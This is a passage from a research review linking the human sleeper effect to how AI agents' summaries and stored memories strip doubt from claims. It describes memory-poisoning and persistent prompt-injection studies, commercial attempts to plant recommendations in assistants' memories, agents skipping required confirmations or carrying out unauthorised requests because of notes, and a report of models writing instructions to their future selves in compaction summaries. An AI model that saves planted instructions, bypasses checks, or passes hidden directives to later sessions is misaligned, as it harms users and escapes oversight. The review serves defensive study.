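|---|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments, credible candidates | Candidates | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Weak arguments, credible candidates | Arguments | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Strong arguments, less credible candidates | Arguments | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Strong arguments, less credible candidates | Candidates | −0.53 | +0.04 |

Support rose when students had concentrated on the favourable half of the material, whether that was the arguments or the candidates. It stayed level when both halves were good or both were bad. Both kinds of rise appeared again in a third experiment with another topic and a two-week delay. So sources don't necessarily fade faster than arguments. When asked again, people seem to form a new opinion from whatever comes to mind.

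In the first experiment, the students answered a dozen questions about the candidates or the arguments after the first measurement, and thinking about the candidates' merits could have raised support directly. The second experiment avoided this problem by directing the students' attention while they read, but it had only 17 to 20 students in each of these groups. Neither experiment included a group that saw no advertisements.

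The researchers also found that what students remembered could statistically explain the change in support. However, they tested memory after the second opinion question, and their data were equally consistent with students recalling whatever supported the opinion they had just given.

### Source monitoring

Source monitoring is the ability to tell where a memory came from, such as a textbook, a friend or an advertisement. In the forgetting and dissociation accounts, the sleeper effect is a failure of source monitoring, since people remember a claim but lose track of who made it. The differential decay account doesn't require such a failure, because someone could name the source correctly and no longer be put off by it.

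The editor's note experiment tested this. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the students who had read the article where they had recently come across information on the four-day week. Half mentioned the experiment, but only 8.4 percent could report what the editor had written. Kumkale and Albarracín could find such figures for 11 data sets, and influence rose more in those where fewer people remembered the cue.

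We would expect this from forgetting, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. The studies in which people remembered the cue worst also tended to present it last. People who can't recall a note unprompted may also still recognise it, in which case they still have the information but can't easily retrieve it.

Reminders are a better test, because they can restore the source's influence only if people still know whether to trust it. In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the speaker just before the delayed measurement. Agreement with a distrusted speaker fell by 0.21 standard deviations among those reminded and rose by 0.11 among the others, though neither change was clearly different from zero. In a 1972 study by Weber, persuasion fell by 0.76 over seven weeks when the message named its distrusted source 22 times, and barely changed when it named the source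 twice.

### A checklist for sleeper effects

Gruder and colleagues set out four logical requirements in 1978, and later work has added to them. An experiment should show the following before researchers count its result as an absolute sleeper effect.

1. The message persuades people on its own. A group that receives it without the cue agrees more than a group that receives no message.

2. The cue suppresses that influence. The group with the cue starts well below the message-only group but no lower than the no-message group, which rules out a boomerang.

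3. The message still has influence at the later measurement. If the message-only group has already fallen back to the level of the no-message group, the cue has nothing left to release.

4. Agreement rises in the group with the cue, and by more than in the no-message group. A shrinking gap between trusted and distrusted sources isn't enough.

5. Nothing new has reached participants about the topic or the source between the two measurements, including leading questions from the experimenters.

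6. The sample is large enough. The typical group with a discounting cue had 27 people. Detecting a rise of 0.25 standard deviations against a flat control group takes about 290 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of success, if answers at the two times correlate at 0.42, the average in Kumkale and Albarracín's data.

7. The rise appears with more than one message, since a single article about the four-day week accounts for so much of the existing evidence.

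To explain the rise, researchers need to test whether people can recall the cue, recognise it and connect it to the right message, and then whether a reminder brings the doubt back. They also need to give one group the cue before the message and another group the cue after it.

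## How summaries and stored notes strip doubt from a claim

An agent can lose its doubt about a claim as soon as a language model rewrites its conversation into notes, whereas in people the doubt behind a sleeper effect takes time to fade. Compaction rewrites the conversation for use within the same session, and consolidation turns it into short stored statements for later sessions. If the rewriting model keeps a claim but drops the word "probably", an agent reading the notes can't tell from them that the claim was uncertain.

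### How a remark becomes a stored fact

Suppose a user mentions in passing that a colleague, Alice, apparently became an administrator last Friday. A language model extracts whatever might be useful later from the conversation. It shortens each item to a sentence that makes sense on its own, often replaces "last Friday" with a date, and saves the result. When a later request concerns Alice, the program searches the saved notes and adds the closest matches to the agent's context. The note may now read that Alice became an administrator around 19 June, with no "apparently" and no mention of who made the claim.

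Developers' instructions to the rewriting model can encourage it to remove doubt from claims. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, adapted the instructions of several memory systems to a common format that asks for concise declarative sentences. The version based on Graphiti forbids comments about confidence, while the one based on LangMem asks the model to add a caveat to uncertain or reported information.

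Searching the stored notes doesn't restore a lost doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) compared embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Versions of a claim with "probably" or "reportedly" were about as close to the plain claim as a confident paraphrase was, so a search is likely to return any of them. A simple classifier could still separate the hedged embeddings from the confident ones perfectly, so the doubt survives storage as long as the model that rewrites the claim leaves it in.

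### Seven wordings of one false claim

Kwon built an agent that controls access to files and other resources. It could grant, deny or escalate each request. A user named Alice was only allowed to view things, but the agent's memory included a claim that she was an administrator. Kwon put this claim directly into the prompt in seven wordings and tested each of five models on 72 requests per wording. The table shows the percentage of requests that the models wrongly granted. The maximum was 81%, because the false claim would not have wrongly authorised the other requests.

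| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Plain statement, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Plain statement, attributed to an official record | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
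| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hedged wordings led to wrongful approval of 0 to 40 percent of requests, while confident ones nearly always produced the maximum wrongful approval rate. Naming a user as the source clearly affected only Haiku. A confident false claim that Alice had less clearance than she did made all three models tested refuse every legitimate request, so the models weren't simply inclined to grant access.

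In a second task, the agent approved expenses against an inflated budget figure. Attribution again made no difference, but "probably" also had no effect on GPT-4o mini and Qwen. Only a statement that nobody had reconciled the figure worked on all five models, so how well a particular hedge works depends on the task.

Hearsay was the weakest kind of hedge. When a claim was marked "reportedly", four of the five models granted as much access as when it was stated plainly. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt when they explained these decisions, while Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 grants. GPT-5.4, a stronger model that Kwon tested separately, wrongly granted only 5 percent of requests across several hearsay wordings.

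### Two memory products and a word-for-word control

Kwon then passed casual remarks about Alice's promotion through two products that consolidate conversations, mem0 and LangMem, and through a control that stored every message word for word. By Kwon's measure, both products turned every remark into a confident fact, and the control did this to none of them.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The measure counted a stored sentence as confident if no word in it pointed to a speaker, such as "said" or "noted". The control marked the speaker of every message. The remarks Kwon lists were offhand but didn't contain words like "probably" or "rumor", so there was little explicit doubt to remove. Both products reliably removed the attribution, but most of the models had ignored it anyway. Even with the word-for-word records, four of the five models granted the maximum possible share of requests,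 while Sonnet granted none.

A smaller test of Zep, a memory service that updates a network of linked facts, is more informative because the remarks it used were properly hedged. When Kwon entered a "probably" claim about each of 12 people, Zep stored none of them as plain fact. But it stored 11 of 12 rumours as plain fact and dropped the attribution from all 12 attributed claims. Zep also kept the original messages, so its store held both the doubt and a confident version.

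Outdated facts can mislead an agent in the same way, even without an attacker. Kwon wrote four long conversations in which someone mentions Alice's promotion early on. Alice later lost the role, but the agent was never told. Sonnet wrongly granted 69 percent of requests when it used mem0's notes and 75 percent when it used LangMem's. When the same conversations also included the demotion, both products recorded it and the agent wrongly granted no requests.

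The problem in this case is mainly that the information was old, since nobody had doubted the remark and a word-for-word record would have been just as out of date. But rewriting can also hide a claim's age. In Kwon's examples, mem0 gave the promotion an approximate calendar date, while LangMem kept the words "last week", which would mislead an agent that read them in December.

### How often notes lose a qualification

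Zhan and colleagues tested the loss at a much larger scale. They wrote 350 claims and put each into two versions of a conversation, one in which the user stated the claim and one in which it came from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third-party report of the user's home city. Seven models then wrote memories under each of seven instructions.

On average, the models left 74 percent of these second-hand claims out of memory, which avoids the problem but may lose useful information. The table shows what happened to the rest, calculated from the published counts for all seven models combined. "Stored as plain fact" means that the memory left out the claim's qualifications, such as that it was only a report or a suggestion.

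| Instruction based on | Second-hand claims stored | Of those, stored as plain fact |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, adapted to exclude source details | 17% | 96% |
| Mem0, older version | 8% | 95% |
| A minimal instruction | 25% | 85% |
| Letta | 30% | 73% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 72% |
| Mem0, newer version | 34% | 50% |
| LangMem | 34% | 47% |

The two instructions with the lowest rates both ask the model to keep track of who made a claim or how certain it was, yet they still failed about half the time. The 47 percent rate for LangMem's instruction also suggests that Kwon's 100 percent is specific to the remarks and scoring method used there.

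Repeated rewriting adds to the risk. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had one model keep structured records of who could approve which purchases, system changes and trades, and a second model use those records to act on requests. The second model carried out 0.8 percent of unauthorised requests when the first wrote its records once from the full history, but 27.7 percent when the first updated them step by step, seeing only the old records and the newest messages.

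In one case, an approver had narrowed a buyer's permission to lunches only. A later accounting entry listed the supplier under lunches and refreshments, and the model widened the permission to match, although the entry granted no authority. Restating an outdated permission twice raised the share of unauthorised requests that the records allowed from 0.5 to 17.5 percent. When a record wrongly allowed an action, the second model took it in 99 percent of trials, compared with once in 390 trials when the record was corrected.

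These researchers chose situations in which mistakes were likely. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for false statements about permissions in the summaries that two small open models wrote for themselves during constructed office and coding tasks. AI readers checked the summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged and confirmed a false claim of approval in 0.1 percent of one model's summaries and 1.3 percent of the other's. The true rates may be higher because the readers did not check unflagged summaries.

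In 18 of the 42 false approvals that Chu traced, someone had given an approval and then withdrawn it, but the summary left out the withdrawal. Across two sets of replays, replacing the false approvals with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, though Chu decided to combine the sets only after seeing the results. The summaries also added restrictions that nobody had imposed, and did so more often than they added approvals.

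### The same answer, held more or less firmly

A summary can also change how easily new evidence changes a model's answer, even if the answer itself stays the same. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this with coin tosses. If a coin has landed heads k times in n tosses, and every possible bias was equally likely beforehand, then

probability of heads on the next toss = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

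One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a probability of 0.5 that the next toss is heads. After one more head, the first probability rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51. The second estimate has more evidence behind it, but a reader can't tell that from the 0.5 alone.

Li and colleagues measured how many new tosses a model's existing belief counted for. A belief based on 64 tosses should count as much as 64 new ones. Across nine open models, it counted as much as 20 to 53 when the model read the whole sequence and 9 to 151 when it read only the totals, so summaries made beliefs too weak in some models and too strong in others. When the models first wrote the counts into the context while reasoning, the belief counted as much as 58 to 67 tosses with either the sequence or the totals. A test of how well a stored claim resists correction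 therefore needs to add new evidence, because asking for the current answer would miss this difference.

### Is this a sleeper effect?

In Kwon's tests, four of the five models ignored a rumour completely, but every model acted on a plain statement whenever it could. The memory system Zep stored 11 of 12 rumours as facts. If one of those four models saw the rumour first and later saw only the stored fact, its rate of wrongful approval should rise from 0 to 81 percent with no new argument. This prediction combines two separate tests, because Kwon didn't run that sequence.

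The model results fit much of the checklist from the human research. The claim has an effect on its own, the hedge suppresses that effect, and the claim still has its effect later because the stored sentence doesn't fade. Zhan and colleagues' agents without memory serve as the equivalent of a group that receives no message, and they never took the forbidden action. The study's 350 claims also cover far more material than the few articles used to show the effect in people.

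Showing a rise requires measuring the same agent's response before and after consolidation, which nobody has done. The checklist also requires that nothing new reach the participant between the two measurements, but a rewritten note is new text. A closer human equivalent would be an assistant who retypes someone's notes, leaves out the question marks and throws away the originals.

An agent loses the doubt attached to a claim when the claim is rewritten as a summary or note, not by gradually forgetting it. A person who forgets the doubt eventually forgets the claim too, so their agreement falls again. A stored note can have its full effect the first time an agent retrieves it, and it keeps that effect until someone edits or deletes it. A reminder may bring back a person's doubt, but an agent can recover a deleted doubt only if the original text is still available.

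In Kwon's tests, wording mattered more than attribution. Something similar may be true of people, since their agreement also rose more after explicit disclaimers than after messages from distrusted sources, and "recorded but never verified" is a kind of disclaimer.

Kwon concludes that the models respond to confidence and not to source, but the attributions gave them little reason for distrust. A user isn't necessarily unreliable, and it's reasonable to believe an official record if nothing suggests that it's forged. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better track record, so a note without its source would lack information that affects the model's decisions. The omission should make much less difference for Qwen3.8-27B, which made no measurable use of the track records.

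### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to label a memory as unverified. In Kwon's access task, a label cut Sonnet's wrongful approvals from 77 to 18 percent but did not lower the rate for GPT-4o mini or Qwen. With mem0's notes, labelling cut the rate from 72 percent to between 28 and 52 percent, and this time Sonnet had the highest rate. When the memory was correct, the label also led some models to escalate requests they could have decided, which Haiku did 74 percent of the time.

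Kwon also told the agents not to trust the memory and to escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrongful approvals fell to zero in all five models, but the models also escalated every request when the memory was correct. They had no other information about Alice's clearance, so the instruction amounted to telling them not to decide.

Kwon got better results by instructing the extracting model to preserve hedges, attributions and signs of a claim's age. For hedged hearsay, this cut wrongful approvals from 45 to 10 percent and raised escalations from 35 to 70 percent. Statements that were confident from the start stayed confident, and the agent acted on them correctly. The instruction can't help with a false claim stated confidently. When Kwon attributed the claim to any of four invented official sources, all five models granted 83 percent of requests.

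The fourth remedy was a second source. Kwon gave three models a staff directory that listed Alice's true clearance, and they made the right decision every time without escalating. This shows that these models can use information about a source when it helps them choose between conflicting claims. However, the directory was always right and the prompt called it authoritative, so the test doesn't show what happens when the second source is also wrong.

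Labels also worked much better for Zhan and colleagues than for Kwon. Their agents took a forbidden action in 50.3 percent of cases when the memory was a plain fact and in 40.5 percent when its wording included the source. A general warning that memory might be unreliable cut this to 26.2 percent, but it cut correct actions by almost as much. With a label for the claim's authority and rules for what each label allowed, forbidden actions fell to 5.8 percent and correct ones rose slightly. The rules probably explain much of the difference, because a bare "unverified" doesn't tell an agent what it may do with the claim. (The agent still has to follow such rules, unlike in systems that enforce provenance from outside the model.)

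Rebuilding the notes from the full history can restore qualifications that earlier rewriting removed. Cerruti and colleagues did this after every three batches of messages, which cut unauthorised actions from 27.7 to 4.3 percent and slightly increased legitimate ones. The model had to read up to three times as much text, and the benefit could disappear quickly. In one test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5 percent when a rebuild came last, but 48.1 percent when two ordinary updates followed it.

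### Mistaking a summary's verdict for one's own finding

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe something like a human source-monitoring error in a coding agent after compaction. A user had complained that text copied from a terminal program contained stray line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an extension could intercept the copying and clean the text. It decided to build the extension but stated this only in its written reasoning, and compaction happened before it had written any of the extension.

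Woolford and Suzuki froze the session at that moment and restarted it many times with different methods of compaction. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. It did so in 13 of 35 runs with the program's standard summary, and in 24 of 35 with the researchers' own method, which keeps all the agent's visible messages word for word and can search the full history.

The model that wrote the standard summaries couldn't see the agent's reasoning. In 26 of 35 summaries, it flatly stated that an extension couldn't intercept the copying, although the agent had concluded that one could. In the clearest cases, the restarted agent then treated the false verdict as its own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed, and another repeated the verdict and added "Confirmed".

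Most of these agents had referred to the summary or to compaction, so they had signs that the record was second-hand. Twelve checked a specific claim in it, but almost always a minor one about trailing spaces that a quick test could settle. Woolford and Suzuki compare the result to choice blindness, in which people unknowingly receive the option they rejected and then explain why they chose it.

It's less clear that the false verdict caused the agent to abandon its plan. In the Qwen runs, the summary's claims had no clear link to the outcome, and several agents soon overturned a strongly negative summary. On another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, all 20 summaries presented the unfinished work as a completed investigation, and the agent abandoned the plan every time. With a version of Woolford and Suzuki's own method that couldn't recover the earlier reasoning, the agent kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs.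 Both sets of runs start from a single session, and one of the researchers designed the tool they were testing.

Cerruti and colleagues found a related error when they added the acting model's decision log to the history that the first model used to update its records. The first model created 171 permission records supported only by that log, compared with 4 when the added entries had no content. In those records, the agent's own past action served as evidence that someone had authorised it.

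## Influence that returns in a new session

A claim from an earlier session can affect a new one only through the agent's saved memory. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent reads an imported note that tells it to name a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and it saves this as a default rule. Someone then removes the note, but when the user asks for a routine summary in a later session, the agent still names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The summary is complete, so checking only whether the agent finished the task would not reveal the error.

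### Save, retrieve and act

After reading the claim, the agent has to save it, the saved note has to enter the context of a later session, and the agent has to act on it there. The chance of all this happening is

P(influence) = P(save) × P(retrieve | save) × P(act | save and retrieve).

If any of these is zero, the claim's influence ends with the session.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured this chain in two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. They planted an instruction in material that the agent read during a task, then checked whether the agent had saved it to memory. If it had, they made a related request in a new session and checked whether the response followed the instruction.

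| Agent | Saved | Followed later, if saved | Saved and followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | 5% |
| HERMES | 67% | 65% | 43% |

The last column is the product of the other two, calculated for each type of attack and then averaged. "Followed later" counts cases where the agent both retrieved the planted note and acted on it. Dash and colleagues attribute much of the gap to retrieval, because HERMES puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas their version of OpenClaw read its memory only when the agent chose to search it. OpenClaw's 17 percent therefore doesn't measure how often the agent read a planted note and ignored it.

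Testing a note with a single follow-up request also underestimates how much it can do over time. If a note had a 17 percent chance of taking effect in each relevant session, independently of the others, it would have about an 84 percent chance (1 − 0.83^10) of taking effect at least once in ten such sessions. The true figure is probably lower, because some notes may never match what the user asks for.

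### How outside text gets into memory

Dash and colleagues describe four ways for outside text to enter an agent's memory. The text may contain a request to save something, which the agent obeys as if it came from the user. If the developer has told the agent to save anything relevant, the agent may decide that a passage qualifies. Compaction may carry the text into permanent memory along with the rest of the session. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, which can include a step from the outside text.

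When the text asks the agent to save something, the text determines what the agent stores. Otherwise the model decides what is worth keeping, so a false claim only has to look useful to be saved. When the researchers presented false claims as ordinary facts, with no request to save them, OpenClaw saved 8 percent and HERMES 65 percent. They attribute the difference to HERMES's looser rules about what to keep and to its memory filling up easily, which triggers compaction.

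These rates come from one model. For email, chat and web tasks, the researchers pasted in the outside text, labeled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

### False posts on a social network for agents

Zhang and colleagues studied OpenClaw's heartbeat, the scheduled check that runs while the user is away, and followed false claims through the whole chain. They built an isolated copy of Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents, so that no real agent would see the false posts. Their agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw.

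They wrote nine posts. Three recommended software versions with known security flaws, three promoted invented financial services with a hidden weakness, and three discussed research papers that don't exist. None of the posts told the agents what to do. The five agents differed only in their assigned personas, such as "Bold" or "Skeptical".

In the first test, each agent read a post during a heartbeat and then got a related task in the same session. The researchers varied authority by attributing the post to either a moderator or an ordinary user. They varied consensus by having either every comment endorse the post or at least one express doubt. Both affected the agents, but consensus mattered more. The posts kept considerable influence without the moderator's status but much less without the consensus. With both signals present, agents followed the false claim in 47 percent of runs on average,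 ranging from 17 percent for the Skeptical agent to 61 percent for the Bold one.

This comparison is uneven because removing authority only took away the author's status, while removing consensus added a reason to doubt the claim. The result may show how much one doubtful comment protects an agent, rather than how persuasive agreement is. That would fit Kwon's finding that models responded far more to explicit doubt in a stored claim than to the claim's attribution. Testing posts with no comments would help separate the two effects.

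### From the post to a new session

The second test used posts with both signals. After reading a post and doing some unrelated tasks, the agent received one of four requests to save what it had learned, or no request. The strongest request was to review the whole session and save useful findings to its long-term memory file. None of the requests mentioned the false claim. The researchers then started a new session and gave the agent the related task.

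| Request to save | Saved the claim | Acted on it later | Acted, given saved | Acted on it later, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 0.67 | 11.1% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 0.61 | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 0.66 | 22.2% |
| Explicit review of the session | 91.1% | 75.6% | 0.83 | 42.2% |
| Explicit review, one false post among 20 | 28.9% | 17.8% | 0.62 | 11.1% |

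The "acted, given saved" figures are the rate of acting divided by the rate of saving, for example 75.6 / 91.1 = 0.83. They cover both retrieving a saved claim and acting on it, and they are accurate only if no agent acted on a claim it hadn't saved.

Without a request to save the claim, no agent kept it or acted on it in the new session. Yet posts with the same social signals had misled agents in 47 percent of runs within a single session. A claim's initial persuasiveness is therefore a poor guide to whether it will return, unless something causes the agent to save it. The finding that no agent kept the claim applies only to this setup, since HERMES often saved false claims without a request from the user.

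In the last row, the agent browsed a feed in which only one post in 20 was false. The percentages fit 45 runs per row, so 13 agents saved the claim and 8 of those acted on it. When agents read the false post alone, 41 saved the claim and 34 of those acted on it. The other posts therefore cut saving by about two thirds. The share of agents who acted on the claim after saving it also fell, from 0.83 to 0.62, but with only 13 saved claims that drop could easily be chance. The crowded feed seems to have protected agents mainly by making them less likely to save the claim.

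Claims saved after the explicit request also took effect more often than those saved after the three weaker requests (34 of 41, against 38 of 59). One possible reason is where the agent saved them. The explicit request named the long-term memory file, which Zhang and colleagues say OpenClaw loaded at the start of each session. The files they list as loaded don't include the daily notes, where agents may have saved some of the other claims. Automatic loading could also help explain why these rates are much higher than the 17 percent that Dash and colleagues found in a later version of OpenClaw, though the models and tasks also differed.

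Web search gave partial protection, cutting the rate of acting from 75.6 to 42.2 percent after the explicit request and from 17.8 to 11.1 percent with the crowded feed. It helped most with the financial services (from 73 to 20 percent), even though these were invented and a search couldn't have found the truth about them. Perhaps finding no trace of a service made the agent cautious. For the software flaws, which public advisories described, the rate fell only from 80 to 60 percent. In the single-session test, search lowered the average only from 47 to 44 percent.

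Each topic had only 15 runs per condition. Haiku 4.5 also judged whether the agents had been misled, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgments. Since a later update, OpenClaw deletes heartbeat exchanges from the transcript if the agent found nothing urgent, so current versions may give different results.

### What agents do with a note they have read

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) loaded notes into new sessions automatically, so whether the agent would retrieve them was not a factor. The notes came from harmless sessions with no attacker and no false claims. During minor coding chores, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote a note about the instruction. In the new session, the agent faced tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing payment settings.

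Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check less than 1 percent of the time. With a note, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81 percent of cases and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. On single-decision tasks, notes produced 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as loading the original transcript did. On tasks with a batch of decisions, the transcript could be as harmful as the note.

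A judge model rated 93 percent of the notes as broader than the user's instruction. But a note's breadth didn't reliably predict how often an agent acted unsafely. Agents can also apply a note, or even a transcript, beyond its stated scope.

These notes affected judgement as well as caution. With a note from a session in which an upset user had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems 55 percent of the time when told the user had written it, compared with 21 percent without the note.

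Models don't always act on what is in their memory. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that false memories changed only 82 of 1,064 answers to multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4-Mini changed almost none, while the small model Phi3-14b changed 34 percent of its answers on cybersecurity. A model can compare a false note about cybersecurity with what it learned in training, but it can't check a note about a user's wishes this way.

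An agent can recognise the right answer and still follow a misleading association in its memory. In one case in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. The agent recognised that the correct answer was 61, but doubled it and answered 122.

A note's position may matter less than its content. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) found that memories conflicting with the task did the same damage across 231 long tasks whether they were in the system prompt or at the bottom of each page the agent read.

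### Notes that produce more notes

A false note can keep an agent from discovering the error. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent in a game world had noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. An agent that avoids placing blocks gets few chances to learn that placing works. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built taller towers, so the note had been hurting its performance.

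When an agent acts on a note, it also leaves a record that seems to support the note. Suppose an agent's notes falsely list a supplier as the company's preferred one. The agent orders from that supplier, and the order goes into its log. When a model later turns the log into notes, it may add that the company regularly buys from this supplier. The new note seems to confirm the first, although it exists only because of it. Cerruti and colleagues found the same pattern when a model created permission records from an agent's past decisions.

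Even a failed attempt can reinforce the mistake that caused it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent justifies a mistake while reviewing its work and saves the justification as a lesson. In its example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and saves advice to reorder them and try again.

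In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe "error reproduction", a cycle in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's actions and the records of those actions lead to a new faulty rule. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove those records or any rules already drawn from them. If each use of a rule had a 10 percent chance of producing another with the same error, the chance of at least one copy after ten uses would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

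The researchers compared agents that stored the rules they drew from past tasks with agents that stored only records of those tasks and wrote temporary guidance for each new one. With Llama 4 Scout, using temporary guidance instead of stored rules raised success from 26.7 to 54.7 percent on household tasks and from 34.0 to 46.3 percent on shopping tasks. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gains were only 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points.

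Stored rules clearly did harm here, but reuse alone could have caused it, even if they led to no new faulty rules. To check whether faulty rules lead to more faulty rules, Wang and colleagues flagged rules that agents succeeded less often after retrieving. In most of six settings, rules derived from work done under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. This is only a correlation, and a run of difficult tasks could make both the old rule and the new one look harmful.

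Procedures may be especially vulnerable to this cycle. HERMES revises its saved procedures after using them. Dash and colleagues argue that a planted step can become entrenched because HERMES treats any step that ran without an error as confirmed.

The cycle can also include other agents. In the setting of *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), an honest agent that accepts a fabricated claim can publish an article supporting it, and another agent may later find that article in a search. The article looks like a separate source, and some models, such as GPT-5.4, give much more weight to reports that seem independent.

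### Notes that get worse with updating

Notes can make a model perform worse even when all the information behind them is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could already solve without notes, then tried the same puzzles again. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but when it updated them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 53 percent by the tenth round.

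Both versions used the same solutions, so the repeated rewriting caused the loss. Step-by-step updating damaged Cerruti and colleagues' permission records in a similar way. In the puzzle study, the model sometimes combined lessons from unrelated puzzles or left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. Agents in *The Memory Trap* similarly left the context out of their notes.

Stronger models also had this problem when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 percent with it, and fell to 68 percent after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 percent and then fell to 48 percent, so its memory was still helping at the end. Some decline from a peak is expected, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually followed by a lower one.

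Repeated rewriting could also garble a planted claim until it had no effect. The study tracked only useful lessons, so it doesn't show how quickly a false claim would lose its effect.

### Stores that clean themselves or fill with a falsehood

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a very simple version of an agent reading its own notes. The notes began as ten records about an invented company, nine with the same false figure and one with the true figure. At each of 150 steps, a model read eight random records and answered a question about the company, and its answer became a new record. The program never deleted anything, and nobody told the model which figure was right.

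If f is the false share of n records and g is the chance that the next answer is false, then

expected change in f = (g − f) / (n + 1).

The false share of the store therefore tends to grow when the model gives the false figure at a higher rate than that share, and to shrink when the rate is lower. With the starting store, one true answer lowers the share from 90 to 82 percent, and one false answer raises it to 91 percent. The models were also more likely to give the false figure when more of the records they read contained it, so a change in either direction could reinforce itself.

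Most runs ended near one extreme or the other. Of the first 15, eight ended with at most 31 percent of the records false, six with at least 93 percent false, and one with 51 percent false. The balance was much worse across 220 runs, where 39 stores lost most of their false records and 173 filled with them. The state of the store after two steps correctly predicted the outcome in 12 of the first 15 runs, and its state at step 30 was no more accurate a predictor.

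Results varied widely between models, but more capable models weren't necessarily safer. The store filled with false records in all 44 runs with the small model Qwen3-8B and in all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prior knowledge offered some protection in tests with real facts. When every record a model read was false, it repeated the falsehood 71 percent of the time for the facts models knew least well and 41 percent of the time for those they knew best.

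These results apply to a store that never deletes anything and retrieves records at random, whereas many real systems replace old notes and search for the most relevant ones. When 10 percent of the records were false at the start, retrieving records by similarity of meaning instead of at random lowered the share of runs that filled with false records by 50 percentage points. It made little difference when 90 percent were false at the start.

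### Planted memories in real products

Companies have already tried to plant recommendations in the memories of commercial assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different attempts by 31 companies in 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic. Most were behind buttons or links that offered an AI summary of a page. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request that also asked it to remember the company, for example as a trusted source.

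All the companies were legitimate businesses, including health and finance sites and one security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that their makers advertise as a way to get websites cited by AI.

Many of these requests are for the assistant to store a peripheral cue (that a source is trustworthy) without any argument for it. In people, the advantage of a good reputation tends to shrink over time, but a saved note doesn't fade, and it can affect answers to questions the company never saw.

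Microsoft's figures count all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. In a demonstration with a fictional website, the site appeared among an assistant's saved memories afterwards. Microsoft also says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its own assistant, Copilot, no longer behaved as earlier reports had described. The evidence is good that companies are attempting this and that saving can work, but these cases don't measure what happens after that.

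Dash and colleagues cite security researchers' reports of similar problems in Google's Gemini and in Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. Unauthorised instructions can also come from the model itself. According to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some models in training had written such instructions into compaction summaries, which could carry over into their later contexts.

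## What durability means for persuasion-based attacks and defences

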